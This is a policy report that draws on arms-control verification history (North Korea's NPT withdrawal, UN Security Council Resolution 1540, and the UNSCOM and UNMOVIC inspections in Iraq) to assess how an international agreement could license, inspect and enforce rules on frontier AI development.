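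The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force. In the meantime, the inspectors practise. In November 2026, about 250 experts gathered in the Namibian desert to search for signs of a simulated nuclear test. According to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), it was only the third exercise of its kind, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. An AI commission on this model could test monitoring devices, train inspectors and collect data that states chose to share, but it could not demand to see an undeclared data centre.

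Negotiators can also start with few members. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It entered into force the following June, and inspections started a month later. The two governments saved time by using their own inspectors instead of founding an agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that cooperation among allied governments' AI safety institutes could grow into an international agency. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason for other governments to join. Belfield says the institutions "may take years or decades" to build, even with this gradual start.

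### Founding times and the pace of AI

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success.

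At one doubling every four months, UNSCOM's ten weeks would cover a little over half a doubling, UNMOVIC's wait almost nine, and the time from the chemical convention's adoption to its first inspection about fourteen. These numbers are meant for comparing durations, not for forecasting. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, and the trend could slow or speed up.

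The comparison also doesn't measure how dangerous the models will be, because a model that can work for longer is not necessarily more harmful. It doesn't give a typical founding time either, because the table has few cases and, apart from the test ban, leaves out attempts that failed. Negotiators spent more than six years on inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention before the talks collapsed in 2001, and resolutions that a permanent member vetoed have no founding date. Founding time also depends on urgency. Once the NPT was in force, states agreed on its model safeguards agreement in about ten months.

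If negotiators fixed a compute threshold in the main text of an AI treaty, it could be badly out of date by the time inspectors arrived. Several governments have used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute as the threshold for extra scrutiny. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from four years earlier. The chemical convention took slightly more than four years to get from signature to legal force.

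Rights to enter a building, read logs or question engineers should go out of date more slowly than thresholds, so negotiators could put the rights in the main text and the thresholds in an annex that is easier to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way. Its Executive Council can recommend a technical change to most parts of the annexes, and the change is approved if no member state objects within 90 days.

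## Binding states that refuse to join

A treaty in force does not bind a holdout, meaning a state that is able to do what the treaty forbids and either stays outside the treaty or leaves it. Members can refuse to trade with the holdout or ask the Security Council for help, but they cannot send it inspectors. The Council can bind a holdout by resolution. Since 2001 it has several times given the same order to every state, but it has never sent inspectors to every state to check that they obeyed.

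### How North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice to all other parties and the Security Council, and say what the events are. Under the treaty, no court or conference can reject those reasons, so the notice period mainly gives other governments time to talk the state out of leaving. If they fail, inspections usually end too, because the standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains a party to the NPT.

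North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA had demanded a special inspection. It suspended the notice on 11 June, during talks with the United States, one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003, after expelling the IAEA's inspectors, North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since only one day of the old notice remained.

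Governments and lawyers still disagree about whether North Korea validly withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Article X does not mention suspending a notice of withdrawal. On a strict reading, North Korea gave up its first notice when it stayed in the treaty, so it needed a new one, with new reasons and another three months. If the 2003 announcement counted as that notice, North Korea left on 10 April 2003. If the announcement was defective, for example because North Korea did not properly notify every party, it may never have left. The other parties have avoided ruling on the question. At their meeting in spring 2003, the chair took temporary custody of North Korea's nameplate so that they would not have to decide whether it was still a party.

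A ruling on whether North Korea had validly withdrawn from the NPT would probably have changed little. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, and the Council adopted no measures that year. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. In the same resolution, 1718, the Council ordered North Korea to follow the rules for NPT parties and the terms of its old safeguards agreement. North Korea therefore owed those duties as a UN member, whether or not its withdrawal had taken effect. But inspectors returned to its main nuclear site in 2007 under a deal negotiated with five other governments, and North Korea expelled them again in 2009. Russia later vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions.

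In Resolution 1887 (2009), the Council promised to take up any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. Neither statement stops a state from leaving with what it gained as a member. A government could join an AI treaty to obtain advanced chips, give three months' notice and keep the chips. Negotiators could reduce that risk by requiring inspections of the supplied hardware to continue after withdrawal, though inspectors would still need the state to let them in.

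### The states outside the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which no member has withdrawn, has almost the same exit clause. Article XVI requires 90 days' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that prompted the withdrawal. A departing state keeps its duties under other rules, in particular the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war.

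By 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties, and four UN members remained outside it. Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. Egypt has long linked its decision not to join to Israel's refusal to join the NPT. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated that North Korea holds 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors have no right to look for them.

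The convention puts some pressure on outsiders by barring members from supplying them with chemicals on the two more tightly controlled of its three lists. This matters to states whose chemical industries need imports, but it has not been enough to bring in the last four. An AI treaty could apply much more pressure by restricting advanced chips, which few countries can make, though this would have the least effect on the states that control the supply.

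### What the Council ordered in Resolution 1540

The forerunner was Resolution 1373 of September 2001, in which the Council ordered all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists refuge and freeze their assets. Many of the financial rules came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by then. The Council made those rules binding on all states without waiting for more to join the treaty.

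President George W. Bush proposed a resolution on weapons of mass destruction to the UN General Assembly in September 2003. According to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a history of the text by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the United States circulated a draft in December, and the permanent members discussed it among themselves for months before showing it to the elected members. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan 2005) describes how the proposal narrowed over that time to a code of conduct that all five could accept. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology, which made it much easier to argue for acting quickly.

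The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004, about seven months after Bush's speech. In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), it invoked Chapter VII and gave all states three orders:

- They must not support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.
- They must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of these things, and from attempting, assisting or financing them.
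- They must set up domestic controls over the weapons and related materials. These include keeping accounts of them, guarding them, policing borders and controlling exports, with checks on the final user and penalties for violations.

These orders bound states that had refused the treaties. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, but from that day they had to account for and secure nuclear materials. The Council did not require them to give up their weapons or accept IAEA inspectors. It defined a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so a government's own weapons programme falls outside the prohibition. It also said the resolution does not alter states' rights and obligations under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW.

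### A committee that reads reports

The Council first set up the 1540 Committee for two years. It has extended the mandate several times, most recently in November 2022, when it voted unanimously to continue it until 30 November 2032. This sunset clause (a date on which a mandate ends unless the Council renews it) applies only to the Committee. The orders to states have no end date. If the Council did not renew the mandate in 2032, every state would still have to maintain its controls, but the Committee would no longer exist to review them.

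States describe their laws in national reports, whose format and contents they choose themselves, according to the 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting*. A Group of Experts helps the Committee enter the information in a matrix, a table that sets each state's measures beside the resolution's requirements. Most of the information comes from the reports and the rest from other official government sources. A note on the approved form says that the matrices ["are not a tool for measuring compliance"]. The Committee uses them to discuss gaps with governments and to match states that want help with others that can offer it.

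The Council called for first reports by 28 October 2004. By December 2005, 124 states had sent one, and by April 2006, 129 had done so and 62 had not, according to the 1540 Committee (2006). By March 2026, 185 of 193 UN members had reported and 157 states had named an official as a point of contact, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council's work.

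A high reporting rate does not show that states have the laws or enforce them. Six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had enacted export control legislation by March 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Council had ordered every state to have export controls almost 22 years earlier. Some governments lack the staff to draft such laws. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, surveyed the points of contact, reaching 105 of them and getting 34 replies. Many of the officials who replied found reporting difficult and were unclear about their role.

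The experts can do little about a state that ignores the resolution. They have no mandate to approach a government unprompted, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, and neither they nor the Committee can carry out inspections. The Committee must also approve the experts' proposals under a no-objection procedure, so any of its fifteen members can block one, even those without a veto in the Council. The United States complained in 2022 that no other Council body worked under "such self-defeating constraints". Russia wanted to keep the constraints and warned against the Committee becoming "an invigilator, controller or judge", according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022).

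Disputes on other subjects affect the Committee too. In March 2026 it had only six of its nine experts and no chair, so the United States briefed the Council in the chair's place. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that Council members had still not agreed on committee chairs by mid-September. The deadlock was mainly over sanctions on Iran.

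### The objection that the Council was legislating

Critics of Resolution 1540 said that the Council had bound states to rules they could have declined in a treaty. They argued that its Chapter VII powers were meant for particular crises, whereas this resolution set permanent rules for every state. Fifteen states had written the rules, and the five with vetoes all had nuclear weapons that the rules let them keep.

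In 2004 India objected that the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked who would "monitor the monitors". Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, also questioned whether such an unrepresentative body should make rules for the world, though it voted for the final text. Indonesia objected too, and repeated its concern in a 2007 Council debate, where Cuba criticized the resolution's "deliberately ambiguous provisions".

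Supporters replied that the weapons treaties left an urgent gap. The treaties mainly regulated what states did, had different memberships and covered private networks like Khan's poorly. A new treaty would have taken years and might have left out the countries where such a network would choose to operate. Supporters could also argue that every UN member had already agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.

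The legal objection has weakened with time. Most governments have reported under the resolution, and the Council has used the same method again, as in 2014, when it ordered states to criminalize travel abroad for terrorism. India, back on the Council in 2022, voted to extend the Committee's mandate and called full implementation "far more important" than in 2004, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). The complaint about fairness is harder to answer, and a resolution on AI would invite it again if the countries with the leading companies wrote rules that mostly restrained everyone else.

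### What a similar resolution on AI could do

The Council could order every state to license data centres above a set amount of compute, and to make companies protect the weights of models with specified dangerous capabilities. It could also require controls on exports of advanced chips, including checks on who ends up using them. Each duty has a close counterpart in Resolution 1540, which already requires states to regulate the private owners of dangerous materials.

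This method suits AI because companies do most AI development. A government can refuse a licence, demand records or prosecute a director, none of which an international body could easily do itself. The Council's orders would also apply in countries that had stayed out of an AI treaty, so a developer could not lawfully escape the rules by moving its data centre to one of them. Large data centres should be easier to license than many dual-use chemicals, because there are far fewer data centres and they need a lot of power. Model weights would be harder to control, because anyone who obtains a copy can make more.

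The definition of a non-state actor would need to change, because if the Council copied its 2004 wording, it might exempt the developers that matter most. A company that trains a model under a government licence could claim to be acting under the state's lawful authority, and a company working for the armed forces would have a stronger claim.

A larger problem is that governments would have to enforce the rules against companies they want to succeed. Most governments do not want terrorists to have nerve gas, so they have their own reasons to enforce Resolution 1540, and those that fail often do so because they lack staff or money. A government that sees its leading AI company as a source of wealth and military strength has reasons to license it generously and report full compliance. Under the 1540 model, the Committee would enter that report in a matrix. It could not check a data centre's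 logs or look for data centres that the government had left out.

The Council could give a new committee stronger powers, such as a right to question governments without an invitation. But the permanent members have not agreed to give the 1540 committee's experts that right, even though they broadly share the committee's goal.

### Proposals that link the resolution to AI

Some AI controls may already fit within Resolution 1540. Punzi (2024) notes in *New technologies and AI* that an autonomous system specially designed to deliver one of the banned weapons counts as a means of delivery. The resolution's text suggests that it can also cover dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, although Punzi thinks they seem to fall outside it. The resolution defines "related materials" to include technology on national control lists that "could be used" to design or make the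 weapons. A state could therefore put a model that helps design pathogens on its list and treat it as a related material, although the resolution does not require this.

Punzi wants the Council to widen the resolution to cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for carrying out the new provisions. That would make the duty explicit for models that help people build such weapons. The change would not cover other risks from advanced AI, and Punzi does not propose licensing data centres or inspecting developers.

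Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* treats AI-enabled weapons, such as the autonomous drones reported in Libya, as a danger in their own right. It suggests either amending Resolution 1540 or adopting a separate UN resolution on emerging technologies, with better monitoring and cooperation with private companies in both cases. Because the focus is on weapons that armed groups might obtain, even a new resolution would not necessarily cover a company training a general-purpose model.

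*Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article on the difficulties of applying Resolution 1540 to AI, is more cautious. It identifies problems in defining which AI items to control and in verifying that buyers use them as declared. Controls would have to depend on the user as well as the destination country. The article warns that this could shift the resolution's focus from non-state actors to states. That would bring it closer to governments' rivalry over AI and make agreement in the Council harder.

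The Committee must complete its next full review of the resolution by December 2027, and governments could use it to raise AI. During the previous review, which ended in 2022, Council members argued even over how the report should refer to new and emerging technologies, and they settled on fairly general recommendations.

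## UNSCOM in Iraq, 1991–1998: what imposed inspection achieved and where it stopped

UNSCOM had the inspection powers that the 1540 Committee lacks. Over more than seven years, its inspectors supervised the destruction of a large chemical arsenal and exposed a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied. But they could never confirm that Iraq had nothing left, and their work ended with American and British air strikes in December 1998.

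### The mandate and the oil embargo

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. It required Iraq to accept the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of its banned weapons, stocks of chemical and biological agents, components, and research and manufacturing facilities. Iraq also had to promise never to acquire such weapons again, and the Secretary-General was to plan long-term monitoring of its compliance.

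Iraq had fifteen days to declare its weapons. The Secretary-General then had until mid-May to propose a plan, under which Iraq would hand over everything within 45 days of the Council's approval. Many Council members and inspectors expected the job to take a year at most, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review of both Iraq inspectorates by their own staff.

The Council had imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for the war and agreed that Iraq had met all its weapons obligations. This gave Iraq a strong reason to cooperate, but partial disarmament brought no relief under that paragraph. Because the decision required the Council's agreement, a single permanent member could also keep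 the ban in place with its veto.

Iraq came to doubt that it would ever get sanctions relief. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. UNMOVIC later thought Iraq had concluded that the embargo would stay however much it cooperated. If so, paragraph 22 gave Iraq much less reason to cooperate than before.

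### What the inspectors had a right to do

Although the Council had imposed the inspections, the United Nations still made an agreement with Iraq on how they would work. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar proposed the terms on 6 May 1991, and Iraq's foreign minister accepted them on 17 May. The letters, which the United Nations published in its legal yearbook, gave UNSCOM the right to:

- travel anywhere in Iraq without advance notice
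- enter any site, above or below ground, including sites Iraq had not declared
- examine and copy any relevant record and interview people
- take photographs from the ground or the air
- take samples of any kind and export them for analysis
- install monitoring equipment
- communicate freely by radio and satellite

Iraq also had to provide free offices and protect the inspectors. Iraqi officials usually learned which site a team had chosen only when the team arrived.

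The Council added to these rights twice that year. In *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*, adopted in August, it condemned Iraq's violations and demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of its weapons programmes. It also demanded unrestricted access to facilities, equipment and records, and the right to fly over the whole country. But in September, Iraq blocked the first team that tried to use UNSCOM's own helicopters.

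In Resolution 715, adopted in October 1991, the UN Security Council approved the plans for long-term monitoring and confirmed that UNSCOM would choose which additional sites to inspect and fly over. Iraq called the plans unlawful and did not accept them until November 1993. The plans bound Iraq from the start, but UNSCOM could not set up full monitoring without Iraq's cooperation.

UNSCOM's mandate was broad but vague in places. The Council affirmed Iraq's sovereignty in the resolution that created UNSCOM, and Iraq used this to argue for limits on inspections of military, intelligence and presidential sites. UNMOVIC concluded that a specific mandate, adjusted as circumstances change, works better than an open-ended one. For AI, the Council would need to state whether inspectors could enter a defence ministry's data centre, and whether they could copy the model weights there or only examine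 them.

### From declaration to monitoring

On 18 April 1991 Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and said it had no biological weapons. UNSCOM's first teams visited the declared sites and inventoried what they found. Between 1992 and 1994, a dedicated team at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, destroyed about 400,000 litres of mustard agent, nearly 83,000 litres of nerve agents and nearly 28,000 munitions.

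To check whether Iraq's declarations were complete, UNSCOM compared the weapons and materials Iraq had bought or made with those it had used, destroyed or kept. The Washington Institute, an American research organization, calls this establishing a "materials balance". Foreign governments supplied information about Iraq's purchases. A gap in the figures could mean hidden weapons or lost or destroyed paperwork.

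In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had failed to declare more than 24,000 chemical munitions and about 90 missiles. It said it had secretly destroyed most of them in the summer of 1991. Destroying them in secret broke Resolution 687, which required international supervision. It also did lasting damage to the accounting, because inspectors could dig up fragments but could not reconstruct exactly what Iraq had destroyed or prove that it had kept nothing.

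Inspectors would find this problem harder with AI model weights. A destroyed missile leaves wreckage, but a government that deleted a banned model before inspectors arrived would have little evidence that it had kept no copy. An AI agreement should therefore require inspectors to be present when a developer deletes a model, or at least require the developer to preserve logs of every copy. Even good logs could miss a copy made outside the recorded system.

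The last stage was monitoring to detect any attempt to rebuild the weapons. In 1994 UNSCOM opened a centre in Baghdad, and by 1998 the centre had up to 100 staff. Resident teams visited factories and laboratories that had civilian uses but could also make weapons. They installed cameras and sensors, sampled air and soil, and flew over sites by helicopter. In 1996 the Council added a system for tracking Iraq's imports of dual-use equipment.

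Iraq secretly continued some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993. UNMOVIC reports that these stopped once the monitoring system was working, and that Iraq resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC had an interest in defending this system, but senior Iraqis also said in interviews that inspections had deterred them.

### VX and the biological programme

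Iraq's declarations could be far from the truth. In 1991, for example, it declared only laboratory research on VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents. In 1996 it admitted producing 3.9 tonnes but still denied filling any weapons with VX. It did not admit until May 1997, after further investigation by UNSCOM, that it had used certain equipment to make the agent.

In 1998 the dispute turned to whether Iraq had put VX in missile warheads. An American laboratory reported traces of VX breakdown products on warhead fragments, but Iraq disputed the finding. In July UNSCOM's experts presented their VX findings in Baghdad, according to a United Nations chronology, and in September the commission held another meeting of international experts on the warheads. UNSCOM's earlier handling of samples weakened its credibility, because in several cases only one national laboratory had analysed them, and UNSCOM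 had not shared them with Iraq.

UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme* starts from Iraq's duty to declare its chemical weapons and have them destroyed under supervision. In 1996, Iraq admitted producing VX, which it had failed to declare for five years despite inspectors' broad rights of access.

Iraq kept its biological weapons programme secret until 1995. In August 1991 it told UNSCOM's first biological team that it had done only defensive research, and it repeated the claim in 1992. UNSCOM investigated imports of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, and found that Iraq could not account for many tonnes of it. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme but denied having made weapons.

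Five weeks later General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then withdrew its latest biological declaration, admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and led inspectors to a large store of documents on a chicken farm. It now declared that it had produced 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax.

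UNSCOM had obtained Iraq's first admission of the programme before Kamel defected, though people often credit his defection with exposing it. The defection then forced Iraq to reveal much more. This order suggests that whistleblowers are most useful to inspectors who already know enough to check what they say.

Inspectors visited Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory, as early as 1991, but Iraq presented it as a civilian plant making animal feed, and access alone did not expose it. UNSCOM supervised its destruction in 1996. AI inspectors could have similar trouble in a data centre, because the same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. They would need the logs and the technical knowledge to tell the difference.

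Iraq's disclosures after the defection did not resolve the questions about its biological weapons program. In September 1997 it submitted its fifth "full, final and complete" declaration, which an international panel of experts unanimously found incomplete, inadequate and technically flawed.

### Blocked sites and a divided Council

Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the first summer. The table draws mainly on a United Nations chronology and gives the most important confrontations.

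| Date | What Iraq did | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1991 | Held a nuclear team in a car park for four days over documents | The Council's president threatened enforcement action | The team left with the documents |
| July 1992 | Kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture | The president declared a material breach of Resolution 687 | Entry after about three weeks, with signs that Iraq had removed items |
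| January 1993 | Banned UNSCOM's aircraft | Two warnings, then French, British and American air raids | Iraq allowed the flights |
| June–July 1993 | Refused cameras at two missile test stands | The president warned of serious consequences | Iraq accepted the cameras |
| March 1996 | Delayed entry to five sites | The president called it a clear violation | Entry after up to 17 hours |
| June 1996 | Refused entry to suspected hiding places | Resolution 1060 | Another refusal the next day |
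| September–November 1997 | Closed three "presidential sites" and expelled American inspectors | Resolutions 1134 and 1137, including a travel ban on officials | The inspectors returned, but the dispute over the sites continued |
| August–October 1998 | Suspended cooperation | Resolution 1194 | Iraq ended all cooperation on 31 October |

Iraq could defeat an inspection by delaying it, even if it eventually let inspectors in. In September 1997, inspectors waiting outside one site filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping the ash into a river. Someone in a data centre could delete logs far more quickly, so an AI inspectorate would need to secure the records remotely before its team arrived, or require operators to keep a protected copy elsewhere.

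In June 1996 Ekéus agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq considered sensitive, to respect its legitimate security concerns. The United States and some allies complained that this was a concession, according to the Washington Institute. Ekéus had little choice, since Iraq had just ignored a resolution demanding immediate access. But the agreement gave Iraq a category of sites with different rules, and in 1997 Iraq claimed that presidential sites were entirely off limits.

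The Council's responses had also become weaker. In *Iraqi Violations of UN Resolutions since the Gulf War* (1997), the Washington Institute complained that the Council was answering Iraq's challenges with "diminishing vigor". Russia had joined the consensus behind Resolution 1060 in June 1996, according to the Security Council's meeting record, but in October 1997 it abstained with China and France on Resolution 1134, which threatened more sanctions. All three wanted a clearer path to ending the existing sanctions.

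In February 1998, with American forces preparing to strike, Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and negotiated an agreement to let inspectors, accompanied by diplomats, visit eight presidential sites under special procedures. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 1154 and threatened the "severest consequences" for violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. Inspectors then visited all eight previously closed sites, but Iraq had had months to remove anything it wanted to hide.

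On 5 August 1998, Iraq suspended cooperation until the Security Council met its demands, including an end to the embargo, according to ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that the Council unanimously condemned the decision on 9 September and stopped its regular sanctions reviews. Iraq ended all cooperation seven weeks later.

Iraq let the inspectors return in mid-November after the United States again threatened air strikes. In December UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff on 16 December. The United States and the United Kingdom began four days of bombing that night, and UNSCOM never resumed inspections.

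### Staff, intelligence and money from governments

UNSCOM relied on a few governments for most of what it needed. In 1998 its New York office had just over 60 staff, more than 40 of them experts lent by UN member states. Governments also kept paying the salaries of the inspectors they lent for missions in Iraq. In the early years this gave UNSCOM some of the best specialists available. But most inspectors went on only one or two missions, and it was hard to show that people paid by a government answered only to UNSCOM.

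The Secretary-General had proposed charging all UN members to pay for an independent staff, but some objected and the Council rejected the idea. UNSCOM relied instead on frozen assets and donations, of which it had spent close to $120 million by October 1996. Its finances became more secure when Iraq began selling oil under a UN scheme that reserved 0.8% of the proceeds for inspections.

Governments' intelligence was even harder to replace. The United States flew U-2 spy planes over Iraq for UNSCOM, and member states supplied satellite images, site diagrams and information about Iraqi purchases. UNSCOM set up its own unit to analyse this material alongside its inspection reports. UNSCOM needed the intelligence because Iraq was hiding documents and moving equipment, but the governments that supplied it also gained influence over where inspectors looked.

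In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Further reports in March alleged that the agencies had hidden their own equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States, but the reports seemed to confirm a charge Iraq had made for years. The first had appeared only weeks after American aircraft bombed Iraqi security organizations that UNSCOM had been investigating.

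Iraq had used accusations of spying to obstruct legitimate inspections, so the fact that some were confirmed does not mean it had acted in good faith. But the damage to UNSCOM was severe, because it needed Iraq to open secret sites and the Council to trust its findings. Both were harder to secure if one permanent member was using the inspectors for its own purposes. UNMOVIC later listed complete independence, in fact and in appearance, as a requirement for any UN inspectorate.

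An AI body would struggle to meet that requirement. The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for a few companies, many of them American or Chinese, and what they saw at a competitor's data centre could be worth billions of dollars. The body would need to train and pay its own inspectors, even if that delayed the start of its work. It would also need rules on what inspectors could tell their former employers and governments.

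### Was Iraq disarmed?

Ekéus argues in his SIPRI essay that UNSCOM succeeded. By his account, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that UNSCOM and the IAEA had completed their task by 1997. He writes that all banned items, facilities and capabilities had been identified and destroyed, and that a monitoring system was fully in place.

The Iraq Survey Group's findings on chemical weapons are less favorable to the inspectors. The group judged that Iraq "unilaterally destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons stockpile in 1991" and found no credible signs that it had resumed producing chemical munitions. Iraq had therefore given up its hidden stockpile long before 1997, but without UNSCOM's supervision.

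Most of the destruction took place in July 1991, shortly after UNSCOM's first inspections, so the inspectors' arrival probably contributed to the decision, even though they did not see it carried out. The Iraq Survey Group recovered a small number of old chemical munitions in 2004, so Ekéus's "all" is slightly too strong, but his broader point holds because these leftovers were not a working arsenal. According to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, Charles Duelfer, who led the group's final work and had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman, told the US Senate that Iraq had also destroyed its biological stockpile and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war.

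Iraq lied to UNSCOM, hid documents and blocked access, which gave inspectors good reason to be suspicious. Critics in the 1990s held that Iraq had thwarted the inspectors, and they wrongly inferred from its conduct that it still had large stockpiles. Iraq was also hiding evidence of past programmes and protecting its leaders' security. Inspectors could not easily distinguish these motives from an attempt to hide weapons, especially after Iraq had destroyed so much of the evidence.

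The critics had a stronger case about Iraq's intentions. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein never gave up the idea of resuming chemical weapons work once sanctions ended and conditions were favourable, though it found no formal written plan for reviving his banned weapons. UNSCOM had removed much of Iraq's capability, but long-term disarmament still depended on continued monitoring.

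The inspectors' contribution is hard to separate from that of sanctions and force. The Iraq Survey Group attributed Iraq's decision not to resume chemical production to its wish to see sanctions lifted. An interim report by the group, quoted by openDemocracy, credited two bombing campaigns, thirteen years of sanctions and UN inspections together. The best evidence that inspections had an effect of their own is that Iraq returned to banned missile work after they stopped in 1998, while the embargo was still in force. This evidence is not conclusive, because enforcement of the embargo had also weakened by then.

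### Which conditions produced the access

Iraq accepted the inspections because it had lost a war and its opponents could attack again. Its willingness to comply changed between 1991 and 1998, though its obligations stayed nearly the same. In January 1993, air raids led Iraq to let UNSCOM's flights resume. In December 1998, a larger bombing campaign ended the inspections. By then Iraq had less hope of sanctions relief, and the Security Council's permanent members no longer agreed on what to require of it next.

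A united vote in the Council was not enough to make Iraq comply. Iraq defied both Resolution 1060, which Russia supported, and Resolution 1194, which passed unanimously. Unity helped most when the permanent members also agreed on what would happen if Iraq refused and what it would gain if it complied.

These conditions would be hard to recreate for AI. No leading AI power has suffered a military defeat that would force it to admit inspectors, and the permanent members can veto inspections of themselves. The closest case would be a smaller state whose AI programme had caused or threatened serious harm abroad. The permanent members might then agree on inspections, particularly if none of them had close ties to the government or its AI company.

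Sanctions would be the easiest of the three conditions to adapt. The Council could restrict supplies of advanced AI chips with less harm to civilians than an oil embargo causes. This would put much more pressure on a government that needed more chips than on one that already had enough for the work inspectors wanted to stop. Cutting off spare parts and cloud services could help, but the government might still be able to run its existing chips for years.

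The Council could also ease restrictions in stages, rather than repeat the all-or-nothing bargain it offered Iraq. It could restore some chip supplies when inspectors had located the existing chips, and more when monitoring was in place and the government had answered questions about past training runs. The original resolution would need to set a clear test and a promised reward for each step. Otherwise a permanent member could withhold relief after the government had complied, and the government would have little reason to keep cooperating.

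## UNMOVIC, 1999–2007: the redesign and the closure

After the bombing of December 1998, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and several members of the Security Council no longer wanted it back. The Council asked a panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim how inspections could resume, and it used many of the panel's recommendations when it created UNMOVIC in December 1999. UNMOVIC inspected the same country with nearly the same legal powers as UNSCOM, so comparing the two helps separate faults that a better mandate can fix from faults in the Council itself.

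### The repairs in Resolution 1284

UNSCOM had borrowed most of its experts from governments, which left it open to charges of spying. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284 (1999)*, adopted on 17 December, required UNMOVIC to treat its staff as international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter. That article forbids them to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC hired and paid its own inspectors, including those it called up from its reserve list.

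Hans Blix, the commission's first chairman, added safeguards. Governments could pass intelligence to UNMOVIC through a single office, but UNMOVIC would give them none in return. It also bought most of its own equipment. Inspectors were to give Iraq part of each sample and keep another part for reference, and at least two laboratories were to analyse each sample independently.

Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, was one critic of the one-way rule. In *WMD and the United Nations* (2004), she argues for protected channels in both directions, so that inspectors and intelligence agencies can correct each other as discoveries come in.

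Some Council members were more worried about the chairman than about his staff. China's ambassador said UNSCOM had misled the Council and withdrawn from Iraq without consulting it, and he demanded "absolute control" over its successor. Under Resolution 1284, the Council had to approve the choice of chairman, his organizational plan and his work programme, and he had to report every three months. A College of Commissioners with sixteen expert members advised him on policy and his reports. The Washington Institute's *From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC* (2000) warned that the Council was now concentrating on supervising the chairman rather than controlling Iraq.

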